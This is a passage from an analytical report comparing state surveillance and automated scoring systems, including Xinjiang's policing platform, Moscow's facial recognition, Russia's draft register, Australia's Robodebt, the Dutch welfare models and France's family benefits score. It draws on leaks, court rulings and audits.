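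The social credit system is separate from the police systems that sort Uyghurs in Xinjiang by supposed threat and from the health codes that officials in Henan misused. Within social credit, the A to D rating is the development to watch. It covers only enterprises, and a plan to extend it to individuals would reverse the policy that the central government has followed since 2019.

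## Leaks and case comparisons on systems used to police populations

China's court blacklist mostly lists people who have lost a lawsuit. In Xinjiang, a north-western region with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, police have used a separate system that helped send people to camps for things like taking phone calls from a sister abroad. The government does not publish the system's criteria. Outsiders know about them from a copy of a phone app, a leaked list of detainees, four secret bulletins and the accounts of people who left.

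### How the Xinjiang platform picks people out

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects records on everyone in Xinjiang and uses an app to send officials the names of people to investigate. Officials report back through the same app. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published by Human Rights Watch in May 2019, describes how the group obtained a copy of the app and had Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse-engineer it. The investigators had no password, so they never saw live data. They recreated many of the app's screens and read the source code for the rest. The app is good evidence of what officials had to ask people and which answers they could choose, but much weaker evidence about the central computers, which Human Rights Watch calls "largely a black box".

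The platform links everything it collects to a person's identity card number. The data comes from cameras, devices that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones, checkpoints, electricity meters, parcel deliveries and petrol stations, where drivers must swipe their identity cards. Officials add other details by hand, including a person's height, blood type, religious practice, bank account and relatives. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials on regular visits to people's homes.

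Many of the things that lead to an investigation are legal and quite ordinary:

| Trigger | What officials have to find out |
|---|---|
| A household uses an unusual amount of electricity | Whether new appliances, building work or farming explains it |
| The person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner | Whether the driver borrowed the car, or bought it without changing the registration |
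| A phone, car or identity card disappears from the records | Where the owner has gone |
| Someone has been abroad "too long" | Why, and whom the person knows there |
| A relative has a new phone number | Why the relative got it |

The app also lists 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and treats avoiding one's own front door as a warning sign. No Chinese law limits how long a person may stay abroad or makes using WhatsApp a crime.

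### From flag to detention

In 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published the China Cables, a set of secret Chinese documents. One of them, the Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017), reports that the platform gave local governments in the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" between 19 and 25 June 2017.

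| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", the official term for the camps | 15,683 | 64% |
| Officials could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained on criminal charges | 706 | 3% |
| Not explained | 419 | 2% |

The local figures for flagged people in the English translation add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total, so one of the digits is probably wrong. The local figures for the camps and for criminal detention match their totals.

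Officials were supposed to check each name before acting, but the checks spared few people. Excluding those whom officials could not detain and those with no recorded outcome, 89% lost their freedom. For every person detained on criminal charges, 22 went to a camp. Most of the reasons the bulletin gives for not detaining someone are practical, such as the person having moved away or somebody using a dead person's documents. It also describes public officials and university students as difficult to handle. If the checks on them turned up nothing, a public official could write a guarantee and a student would receive "criticism and education".

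Some of the detainees appear on a leaked spreadsheet from Aksu prefecture, which lists more than 2,000 names and the reason for each detention. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses it. One woman, whom the organisation calls Ms. T, had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017. When Human Rights Watch rang the number, her sister answered. Officials detained another woman for going to Kashgar once and staying overnight in Hotan once, both in 2013. Some entries give only a general reason, such as being untrustworthy and "born after the 1980s". About a tenth of the people were listed for "terrorism" or "extremism", but the authorities did not accuse any of them of violence. Roughly four in five of that tenth were listed because of a relative.

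Arendt's category of "objective enemies" fits this list well. Officials sent one man on it to a camp because they could not eliminate their suspicion of him.

### Why simple rules were enough

The more detailed evidence suggests that the platform is cruder than the sophisticated, predictive system the Chinese authorities have advertised. James Mulvenon, an intelligence specialist who examined the China Cables for the ICIJ, also described the platform as advanced, calling it a machine-learning system that replaces human judgment. But Human Rights Watch found that much of it seems to work through plain conditional statements, such as one that flags a driver for investigation if they are not the vehicle's registered owner. Two leaked bulletins contain similar filters, which anyone with the records could run in a spreadsheet. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform"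 Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) reports at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times. Its *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken a foreign nationality and applied for a Chinese visa.

Machine learning may still play a part in the central system, which nobody outside has examined. It certainly helped with collecting data, since recognising a face at a checkpoint is a hard technical problem. Officials did not need it, however, to decide whom to detain. Prediction is useful to police who want to avoid arresting the wrong people, but in Xinjiang the orders were to detain everyone whom officials could not clear. Bulletin No. 14 prescribes harsher measures for people with more labels, which amounts to a points system, though the bulletin gives no weights.

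An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch that every locality eventually had a target for arrests, and "so we began to arrest people randomly", including drunkards and people who argued with their neighbours. Later, when the platform lost track of a villager, tired officials would ask whether he had been working in the fields and fill in the form as soon as he said yes. The same software therefore led to mass detention at one time and box-ticking at another, depending on what superiors demanded. One official's account cannot show how common either practice was, but it fits the bulletin's complaint about "mediocre handling".

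The automation contributed scale, since it would have taken a great many police officers to go through the phone, petrol and travel records of four prefectures and produce 24,412 names in a week.

### Control over a whole group

A flag also had consequences outside the camps. Police released a man called Alim after several weeks in detention, but he set off an alarm when he entered a shopping centre. Police advised him to keep away from public places and told him, "They update the list every day." Others could not leave their home district. By 2018 and 2019 officials were using data from the platform to vet applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, to choose model party members, and to select Uyghurs for work in distant factories under close supervision.

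The camps did score detainees. Their manual, another of the China Cables, tells staff to give detainees points for "ideological transformation", study and discipline. The points helped determine whether detainees could contact their families and when they could leave. Unlike Tirole's bundled score, which only produces obedience, the camp score was meant to change people's opinions.

Of the systems in this section, the Xinjiang platform comes closest to totalitarian control. It covers religion, travel, friendship and work. Suspicion in one area carries over into the others, and people have no court to turn to. Because it operates alongside mass detention, it meets Arendt's requirement of terror as well as fitting Linz's emphasis on reshaping people. Human Rights Watch notes that the restrictions on movement are graded, partly because the economy needs workers who can travel, and most of the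 triggers in the app do not mention religion or ethnicity. But the platform can still single out an ethnic group without naming it if the officials acting on its flags detain mostly Uyghurs. China as a whole does not treat its citizens this way, so Xinjiang is a large example of the "pockets" of totalitarian logic that Linz discussed.

The Chinese government rejects all this. Its embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news", described the camps as vocational training centres, and credited them with three years without a terrorist incident. Nearly 200 people did die in riots in the regional capital in 2009, and attacks between then and 2017 killed dozens more. That violence would justify searching for the attackers, but it does not explain why the police were interested in Ms. T.

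### What the leaks leave out

Both leaks are probably genuine. Mulvenon found that the China Cables matched the format of every classified Chinese document he had seen. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 close relatives on the Aksu list, and Human Rights Watch matched two identity numbers from the list with entries on the court blacklist of debtors.

Authentic documents can still give a lopsided picture. The four leaked bulletins run to 11 pages. The Xinjiang Party Committee's Bulletin No. 2 is dated 16 June and its *Bulletin No. 20* (2017) is dated 29 June, so officials were writing more than one a day, and nearly all of them remain secret. Bulletin No. 14 may describe an exceptional week at the start of a campaign. The Aksu list contains only people whom officials detained, so it cannot show how many others received four calls from abroad without consequence.

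People usually leak documents because the contents are shocking, and rights groups look for victims. Their material is good evidence of what a system can do, but poor evidence of what it does on an average day, how often it fails, or how many residents it hardly affects. The leaked documents also date from 2017 and 2018, and there are only hints about what came later. According to a document from January 2020, a state company that built the Xinjiang platform won a contract worth nearly $43 million for a similar system in Yinchuan, the capital of another region with a large Muslim population.

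### Six systems side by side

Comparing several systems is one way to find out whether Xinjiang is a special case. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, makes such a comparison and supports Smuha's claim that democracies can slide into rule by software. They expected the features that help authoritarian control to differ considerably between democracies and autocracies.

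Their study follows each of six systems through ten stages, from the first idea and the public justification to purchasing, design, testing, launch, oversight and present use. At every stage they looked for features that strengthen one of six traits of authoritarian practice:

- *coercive capacity*, the executive's monopoly of force and other means of compulsion;
- *accountability erosion*, the weakening of oversight;
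- *symbolic safeguards*, which exist on paper but restrain nobody;
- *information control*, which includes invasive surveillance;
- *anticipatory repression*, or acting against people in advance;
- *boundary control*, the drawing of lines that exclude certain groups.

| System | Where | Purpose | One feature that the study found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang | Flags residents for investigation | Medical, utility, location and phone data in one place |
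| Sfera | Moscow | Recognises faces in the metro | Police use of a system introduced for paying fares |
| Lavender | Gaza | Recommends military targets to the Israeli army | Analysts who reportedly spent 20 seconds on a check |
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read number plates | Reasons for searches too vague for an audit |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Look for suspects in public | Procedures that vary between deployments |
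| Smart Check | Amsterdam | Flagged welfare applications for possible fraud | More wrong flags for people without Dutch nationality |

The researchers found the features in every kind of regime, contrary to their expectations. They also found that power can be dangerous without being concentrated. In Xinjiang, one authority runs everything and nobody can veto it. Flock's cameras, by contrast, belong to thousands of separate customers, including businesses and homeowners' associations, so when someone misuses the data it is hard to establish who is responsible.

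The study is useful evidence against the idea that only dictatorships build such systems, but its design limits how much it proves. It covers only six cases, chosen partly because enough material existed in English, and most of the searching took place over one month in 2025. More importantly, the researchers counted features that help authoritarian control and left the features that restrain it for future work. That will make a democracy with strong courts look more like an autocracy than it is. For example, Britain's vans and the Xinjiang platform both use camera images, but only the Xinjiang platform has led to people being sent to camps.

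The study's results also seem to vary by regime. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notes that information control and anticipatory repression appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while symbolic safeguards were more of a problem in the United States and Israel. Amsterdam's was the only system that officials formally shut down, after audits had found bias, which suggests that whether a system can be stopped depends more on the regime than on the software.

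### Chosen opponents in Moscow and Henan

Moscow's cameras affect far fewer people than the Xinjiang platform. In 2017 the city announced a network of 160,000 cameras, more than 3,000 of them connected to facial recognition. The metro photographs passengers at the gates and compares their faces with a database. If a face matches someone on a police list, officers arrive within seconds or minutes.

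At first police mainly used the cameras to identify people who had already protested. After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, they began to stop people on their way to protests, or on days when a protest seemed likely. *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, a Reuters investigation from March 2023, reports at least 141 such preventive detentions in 2022, citing the Russian monitoring group OVD-Info. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows that 80 of them took place on two public holidays, 37 on Victory Day and 43 on Russia Day.

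The journalists spoke to 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. Police held them for between ten minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them, but at least 12 signed either a promise not to protest or an acknowledgement of a warning. All but one understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them. The officers did not always know why. The International Press Institute's *Russia* describes a reporter, Ivanov, whom police held for several hours on Russia Day but could not say why. His colleagues worked out that the photograph in the system came from their news outlet's post about his release from an earlier detention.

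OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) counts 595 known uses of facial recognition against dissenters, including the 141 preventive ones. By the end of 2022 detainees had brought 18 lawsuits with the group's support, and in every known case the court of first instance refused to find the detention illegal. But in July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Nikolai Glukhin, whom police had traced in 2019 after he rode the metro with a life-sized cardboard figure of a political prisoner. Russia no longer complies with the court's judgments.

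This is selective repression of the authoritarian kind. The people on the list had criticised the government, usually at a protest, and the police wanted them to stay at home on certain days. A Muscovite who never criticises the government can use the metro for years without trouble. The count includes only detentions that OVD-Info learned about, so the real number is probably higher, but even several times as many would be a tiny fraction of the passengers whose faces the system scans.

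Officials in the Chinese province of Henan did something similar with a public health tool. Several rural banks there froze their customers' savings in the spring of 2022, and in June depositors from across China travelled to the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to demand their money. When they scanned the city's Covid-19 code, their health codes turned red, which barred them from trains and most buildings, although they were not infected and had not been near anyone who was. The city's disciplinary body later found that local officials had deliberately given red codes to more than a thousand depositors, and it punished five of the officials.

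The codes covered the whole population, but officials abused them to target one group over one grievance. This took only a list of names and an official with access, not prediction or new software. The abuse ended partly because it caused an outcry on Chinese social media and Beijing did not defend the officials. But when the depositors gathered to protest in Zhengzhou again in July, men in plain clothes beat them and dragged them away.

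### Russia's draft register

Since 2023 Russia has been building a system that automatically imposes penalties based on database entries. The register of men liable for military service holds their address, job, education, tax, pension, medical and court records, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Draft-Age Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025). A draft office can post a summons there without handing the man a paper copy.

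EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses*, a guide by the European Union's asylum agency, sets out what the law prescribes:

1. The office enters the summons in the register, and from that day the man may not leave Russia.
2. After seven days the law treats the summons as delivered, whether or not he has read it.
3. If he has not reported within 20 days of the date in the summons, he may no longer drive, take out a loan, register property or a vehicle, or set up as a sole trader.

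The Moscow Times dates the travel ban from the seventh day. In either case a man could first learn of it at the airport.

For most of 2025 the system did much less than this. *Russia's conscription system will become year-round starting January 1* (2025), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, quotes the lawyer Artem Klyga, who said that most people with a summons could still leave the country. Nobody had written the rules for activating the other penalties. One Meduza reader who had received notice of restrictions could still take out loans. A cyberattack on the register's developer also revealed a way to cancel summonses and quietly delete certain men's records. It is unclear whom this was meant to protect, but a register that allows it is unlikely to treat the well connected like everyone else.

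Enforcement appears to have tightened in 2026. In September, *Пастка на кордоні* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, reported that rights groups had received more than 70 appeals in two weeks over bans at the border, some from men who had never had a summons. Almost a third of the attempts to cross had failed. These reports call for caution because the source is Ukrainian and men who expect trouble are the most likely to contact a rights group. In August, Vedomosti's *Военкоматы смогут получать доступ к широкой информации о призывниках* (2026) described a draft order that would give the military more data on conscripts and their close relatives. The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) reported that in October Russia's notaries, who certify property sales and other contracts, received a letter about restrictions on men aged 18 to 30. Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization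 as ‘nonsense.’* (2026) places such measures among a series of laws that have closed off ways of avoiding the army since 2022.

The register covers every man of draft age, whatever his politics. Its links to other parts of life look nearly totalitarian, because a man who misses one appointment can lose his car, his mortgage and his business. But its aim is much narrower, since the state wants him to turn up and the penalties don't depend on what he thinks of the war. In this, the register resembles China's court blacklist of debtors more than the Xinjiang platform.

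Appeal is the weakest point of these systems. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) reports that police stopped a 19-year-old in the metro while he was contesting his draft in court. They took him to a conscription centre, where about 20 other young men were reportedly in the same position. Oleg Filatchev, who heads the rights group representing him, said that draft offices flag men who go to court. If he is right, men are being flagged for using a legal remedy.

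### Joining federal records in the United States

American agencies have traditionally kept tax, health and benefit records apart, partly because of confidentiality laws that Congress passed in the 1970s after the abuses of the Nixon years. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to remove the barriers between their databases to find waste and fraud. Immigration enforcement soon became one of the main uses of the shared data. In April the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of people ICE was investigating. ICE then asked for more than a million addresses, and the IRS supplied tens of thousands. In June federal health officials handed over records of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The Department of Homeland Security also expanded a database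 for checking immigration status to let officials search it by Social Security number, which brought in the records of millions of citizens.

The government has a serious legal case. Tax secrecy law has an exception for criminal investigations unrelated to tax, and staying in the country after a final order to leave can be a crime. Another statute requires federal agencies to tell the immigration authorities, on request, what they know about a noncitizen's identity and whereabouts. The administration also argues that an elected government should be able to use information it already holds to enforce laws that Congress passed and to limit benefits to people entitled to them.

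Opponents reply that people gave the information for other purposes, often after officials assured them it would stay confidential. For years the IRS encouraged immigrants without legal status to file tax returns. If filing a return or seeing a doctor can lead to deportation, some of them will stop doing both.

Courts have divided over whether agencies may share these records with ICE. In May 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the tax agreement because its terms stayed within the exception for criminal investigations. In November, after the IRS had sent the addresses, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ruled that the agency had probably shared them unlawfully and halted the sharing. Twenty states sued over the Medicaid records. Judge Vince Chhabria first stopped ICE from using them, then ruled in December that, starting in January 2026, it could have basic details such as addresses and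 immigration status, but not medical information.

As in Xinjiang, an agency combines records from unrelated parts of life to find people. But ICE is looking for people it may lawfully deport, and it doesn't assess their opinions or try to reform them, though being found affects every part of a person's life. Another difference is that judges can intervene, and they have done so against the government's wishes. They act slowly, though, and only after someone has discovered the transfer and sued. Judge Kollar-Kotelly's order came three months after ICE had received the addresses.

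## Inquiries, judgments and audits of welfare scoring

Judges are slow in welfare cases too, and the people waiting for a ruling often live on the money in dispute. One advantage of lawsuits and inquiries over leaks is that officials have to hand over documents and answer questions. In a few places, outsiders have also examined the scoring model itself.

### Robodebt

Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government used software to claim back benefits from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The scheme, known as Robodebt, did not need machine learning, and the wrong claims came from a division calculation.

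Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, bases each payment on what the person earned in that fortnight. The tax office usually knew only what an employer had paid over a year. Software compared the tax office's figure with the income the person had declared to Centrelink and sent her a request to explain any gap, sometimes for jobs she had left years before. If she didn't reply, or no longer had her payslips, the software spread the tax office's figure evenly over the year and recalculated her benefit.

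Under a slightly simplified version of the rules, a benefit of $500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman works for half the year, earning $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and claiming nothing. Then she loses her job and correctly receives $500 in each of the other 13 fortnights, or $6,500 in all. Tax office records show that she earned $26,000 that year. The software divides this by 26, which gives an income of $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she was out of work. On that income her benefit would have been $50, so the software calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,850. Many people also had to pay a 10% penalty, which would add $585 to her bill.

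Averaging income did little harm to people who earned the same wage all year. It produced wrong results for people who worked in some months and claimed in others, the group unemployment benefit largely exists to support. Before Robodebt, staff had sometimes averaged incomes, but they had also asked employers for pay records, and they handled about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt left claimants to find the records themselves and could send out about 20,000 notices a week.

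The law required Centrelink to use people's actual income in each fortnight. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not comply. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled several times that an averaged figure could not prove a debt. The department neither challenged these rulings nor changed its method, and other claimants never heard about them because the tribunal did not publish them. When Madeleine Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court in 2019, Centrelink recalculated it as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. Deanna Amato, who had lost a tax refund to her supposed debt, brought the next case. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and conceded her case eight days later.

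Australians therefore had a right of appeal all along, and it worked for some who used it. But appeals cancelled debts one at a time and left the method in place.

After the 2022 election, the new Labor government set up a Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to the Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled about the need for new legislation. Morrison rejects this. Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, and the Commission was confident that there had been other such deaths. The scheme cost the government more than it saved.

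The first class action settlement, which Justice Bernard Murphy approved in 2021, covered A$1.76 billion of unlawful debts that the government had claimed from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of A$751 million. The government refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. After the Commission's findings the claimants reopened the matter, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Together, the two compensation payments average roughly A$1,350 a person.

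### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake and also accused people of fraud. From October 2013, its MiDAS software (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) compared claims with employers' quarterly wage reports, in some cases spreading a quarter's pay evenly over the weeks. If the figures did not match, the software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used. If she did not answer within ten days, the software could record her as having committed fraud without an official reviewing the case. She then had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of four times that amount, so a disputed $3,000 became a debt of $15,000, which the state could take from her wages and tax refunds.

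The automatic findings ended in 2015, after victims had sued in federal court, and the agency reviewed its old cases. In the first batch of about 22,000 purely automatic findings, 93% were wrong. The full review covered about 40,000, of which 85% were wrong. These are the agency's own figures, and it had no reason to exaggerate them. Where an employee had been involved in the decision, 44% of findings were wrong. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, although the employees may have received different kinds of cases. Even so, a check that lets through so many false accusations is a poor safeguard. A court approved a $20 million settlement in 2024, about ten years after the first accusations.

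### Nationality in the Dutch childcare model

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration, which pays childcare benefit, used a machine-learning model to choose which applications to check. Programmers had trained it on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. Citizenship was one of its inputs, and applicants who were not Dutch citizens got higher scores. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, often while payments were on hold, but they could not see what had produced a score.

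In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. The right to childcare benefit depends on living in the country lawfully, which the tax administration could check directly, so the model did not need data on who was a Dutch citizen. Training on past judgments made the problem worse, because the model reproduced any extra suspicion officials had shown towards foreign families.

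The repayment rule applied after a check, rather than the check itself, ruined people. Until late 2019, if a family received €10,000 towards childcare that cost €12,000 and could prove that it had paid only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000, the tax administration could demand the whole €10,000 back. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law. Parents whom officials suspected of intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary payment plan.

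In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings as "Unprecedented Injustice", which criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each of whom can claim at least €30,000. It isn't clear how many of them the model picked out, since officials also found families in other ways, such as investigating everyone who used a particular childminding agency. The inquiry's findings are strong evidence of discrimination and fit Smuha's account of the scandal, but they can't show how much of the damage the software caused and how much the harsh policy would have caused anyway.

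### The judgment against SyRI

No one had to prove a personal loss to bring down another Dutch system, System Risk Indication (SyRI). Under rules dating from 2014, municipalities, the tax administration and other public bodies could pool up to 17 kinds of data about residents, including their work, fines, property, debts and schooling. A government agency replaced the names with codes, ran a risk model over the combined records and decoded those the model flagged. A second office examined the decoded records and reported some of the people as worth investigating for benefit, tax or labour fraud, but nobody told the people concerned.

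Civil rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued the state. In February 2020 the district court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason to link data. They objected mainly that the state would not disclose the model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the residents could check how it worked. They also noted that officials had used the system only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, which made bias more likely. The state did not appeal.

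The SyRI ruling is the clearest against data linkage among these cases, but it depends heavily on the model's secrecy. A government that published its model could perhaps persuade the same court to accept a similar system. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", on data-sharing partnerships between public bodies.

### Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its training data, which almost never happens, and published an analysis with the magazine Wired in 2023. The model calculated each person's risk score from 315 pieces of information, including sex, age, fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' remarks about the person's appearance. The journalists changed one detail at a time in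 otherwise identical records and found that being a woman or having children raised the score. The city had already suspended the model after its court of audit criticised it.

Amsterdam tried to do better with Smart Check, which was meant to pick out new welfare applications that needed a closer look, a choice caseworkers normally make. It used only 15 facts, such as earlier benefits, savings and the number of addresses on file, and left out nationality, sex, age and postcode. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to a score. It also hired outside consultants to look for bias and sought the views of a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the whole idea.

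The first version, trained on about 3,400 past investigations, still wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Leaving nationality out was not enough, because other facts, such as how often someone has moved, can vary with it. The team then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. To illustrate one common way to do this, suppose the data contains 400 people with a migration background, of whom 60% had made a mistake, and 600 others, of whom 40% had.

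| Past cases | Number | Weight of each | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration background, mistake | 240 | 0.8 | 192 |
| Migration background, no mistake | 160 | 1.3 | 208 |
| Others, mistake | 240 | 1.2 | 288 |
| Others, no mistake | 360 | 0.87 | 312 |

After reweighting, 48% of each group count as having made a mistake, and the model can no longer learn that background predicts mistakes.

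The reweighting largely worked on old data. In 2023 the city ran Smart Check alongside its caseworkers on real applications for about three months, and the bias returned in the other direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It also flagged too many people and was no better than the caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. The most likely explanation is that the new applicants differed from the people officials had investigated in the past, so the correction did not suit them.

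In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project because he could not defend a model that was neither fairer nor more effective than his staff. The city had spent about €500,000 on it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported on the pilot in 2025, after the city gave them access to the model. Amsterdam's pilot is better evidence than any of the court cases on whether software improves on officials, because the city could compare the two on current applications. But it was a single short trial, and a model with more training data might have done better. The city also found the errors before it relied on the scores, so they harmed few people.

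### The French family benefits score

France's family benefits fund, the Cnaf, has scored households since 2011. Its 101 local offices, the Caf, pay 13.8 million households with 32 million members, almost half the population, according to Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026). The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2026) explains that the scoring software analyses these people's data every month and calculates more than 13 million scores.

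The score uses a logistic regression to estimate the risk that a household has been overpaid by at least €600 over six months. The fund fitted the formula to representative surveys of its files. This is an advantage over Rotterdam and Amsterdam, where the models were trained on data about people whom officials had already chosen to investigate.

In January 2026 the fund introduced a new version and for the first time published the code of a model in current use, including the weights. A yes-or-no fact with weight w multiplies the odds of an overpayment by e^w, called the odds ratio. *Mémoire en observations*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's brief for organisations suing the fund, lists these ratios. The ratios below apply to periods for which the fund pre-fills people's income declarations with data from employers and other public bodies.

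| Fact about the household | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Benefits above €1,400 a month on average | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month on average | 2.6 |
| A child over 19 | 2.1 |
| Two or more changes in entitlement to the minimum income benefit within two years | 1.8 |
| Self-employed work within two years | 1.8 |
| A partner without work | 1.3 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.4 |

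The ratios multiply. Suppose a household with none of these features has odds of 1 to 20, a probability of about 5%. With the first three features, the odds are 2.9 × 2.6 × 2.1, or nearly 16, times as high, and the probability is 44%. A household that differs from the first only in earning twice the minimum wage has a probability of about 2%. The starting odds are invented, but the example shows how quickly a few ordinary circumstances of a low-income family raise the probability.

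The model leaves out nationality, sex, address, earlier checks and how often people log in to their accounts, but its results are still uneven. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a working group of the fund's ethics committee, reports that single-parent families accounted for 27% of large, lasting overpayments but 49% of the highest 1% of scores under the old model. About 31% of their files had a lasting overpayment, compared with 18% of all files, so they must make up roughly 16% of households. In the new model they still make up 40% to 43% of the top 5%. They rank high because they tend to have several of the features that raise the score, though single parenthood isn't itself one of them.

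The fund can reply that it is looking where the errors are. Overpayments are common, unlike dissidents, so a score can reach a respectable precision. But a score that is equally precise for two groups can still treat them unequally. Suppose offices flag 200 of every 1,000 single parents and 100 of every 1,000 other households, and find an overpayment in half of the flagged households in each group. Using the rates above, 100 of the 690 single parents without an overpayment face a needless check, or 14%, compared with 50 of about 844 other households, or 6%. The fund could remove that gap by flagging only about 82 of every 1,000 single parents. If half of those flags were still right, 41 of the 690 would face a needless check, which is also 6%. But the fund would then catch only 13% of the single-parent files with an overpayment, against 32% of the others. While the underlying error rates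 differ, an imperfect score can't equalise precision, needless checks and missed overpayments all at once, so the fund has to make a political choice among them.

The fund also defends the score by arguing that a model can't ignore people's economic situation, because benefits depend on income, and that the only alternative would be to choose files at random. It says the purpose is to pay people the right amount, including money they are owed, although the model itself looks for overpayments. It also says that people make the decisions and that the score leads to less than 1% of its 31.5 million yearly checks.

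That last figure understates the score's importance, because most of the 31.5 million checks are automatic comparisons of data. Staff carried out 2.5 million checks on documents or in person in 2024, and about 160,000 of those came from the score. The score matters most for in-person checks, the most intrusive kind. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the independent authority that defends people's rights against public bodies, says that nearly 52% of the 91,000 in-person checks in 2024 began with the score. Households with the highest scores get these checks, which often take place at home, while others have to send in documents.

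How much freedom staff have is disputed. The Defender of Rights found national instructions requiring offices to check the files that the algorithm selects, but also managers who chose among the high-scoring files by their own criteria. The working group's minutes record that 37% of files scoring 0.9 or more went unchecked for a year, but also that offices check nearly all of the top 1%. Both can be true only if many files scoring above 0.9 fall outside the top 1%.

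In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the fund's refusal to abandon the score. In their application, which Amnesty International (2024) has published in English, they allege disproportionate use of personal data and both direct and indirect discrimination. Ten more organisations have since joined. European law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the fund says that its score is not such a decision. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh answers that if the score had no significant effect on who gets checked, the fund would not need it and so would have no right to process the data. The argument is clever but not quite conclusive, because a score can help officials without deciding for them.

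The 2026 report by the Defender of Rights doesn't settle whether the score discriminates, because it left the fund out of that part while the court case was pending. The Defender had already submitted an opinion to the court, which according to La Quadrature du Net confirmed the discrimination. The report did examine the other social security funds and found that they used protected characteristics such as age and sex, and could not show whom their algorithms targeted. It also points out that fraud requires intent, which software cannot detect from a file. All the systems discussed here therefore look for overpayments, even when they are described as fraud detection. In 2024 the family branch classed 49,000 files as fraudulent, about 2% of the number of checks its staff carried out.

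The hearing was due in spring 2026, but in April, a year and a half after the application, there was still no judgment. Meanwhile, the data available for checks is growing. The fund told the Defender of Rights that records from online platforms such as Airbnb and Vinted help it find new targets. The monthly income data that makes declarations easier will also be used to detect fraud. During one check by the pension branch, a woman had to explain photographs that her daughter had posted on social media.

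Local police can also request benefit checks. In November 2026 La Quadrature du Net (2026) filed a second lawsuit, over anti-fraud committees that bring police and welfare offices together. It says that police requests lead to several thousand checks a year, that suspicion is enough to trigger one, and that some yellow vest protesters were checked after being arrested at a demonstration. A former inspector told the group that colleagues would note the number plates of cars outside a woman's home and ask the police who owned them, to find out whether she lived alone. These claims come from a campaign group that is suing, and it does not say how many cases involved protesters. If they are accurate, this kind of link between police and welfare offices makes a welfare office useful for political control, even without a score.

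### How long correction took

| System | In use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2016–2019 | A court case that the government expected to lose |
| MiDAS fraud findings | 2013–2015 | The agency, after a federal lawsuit |
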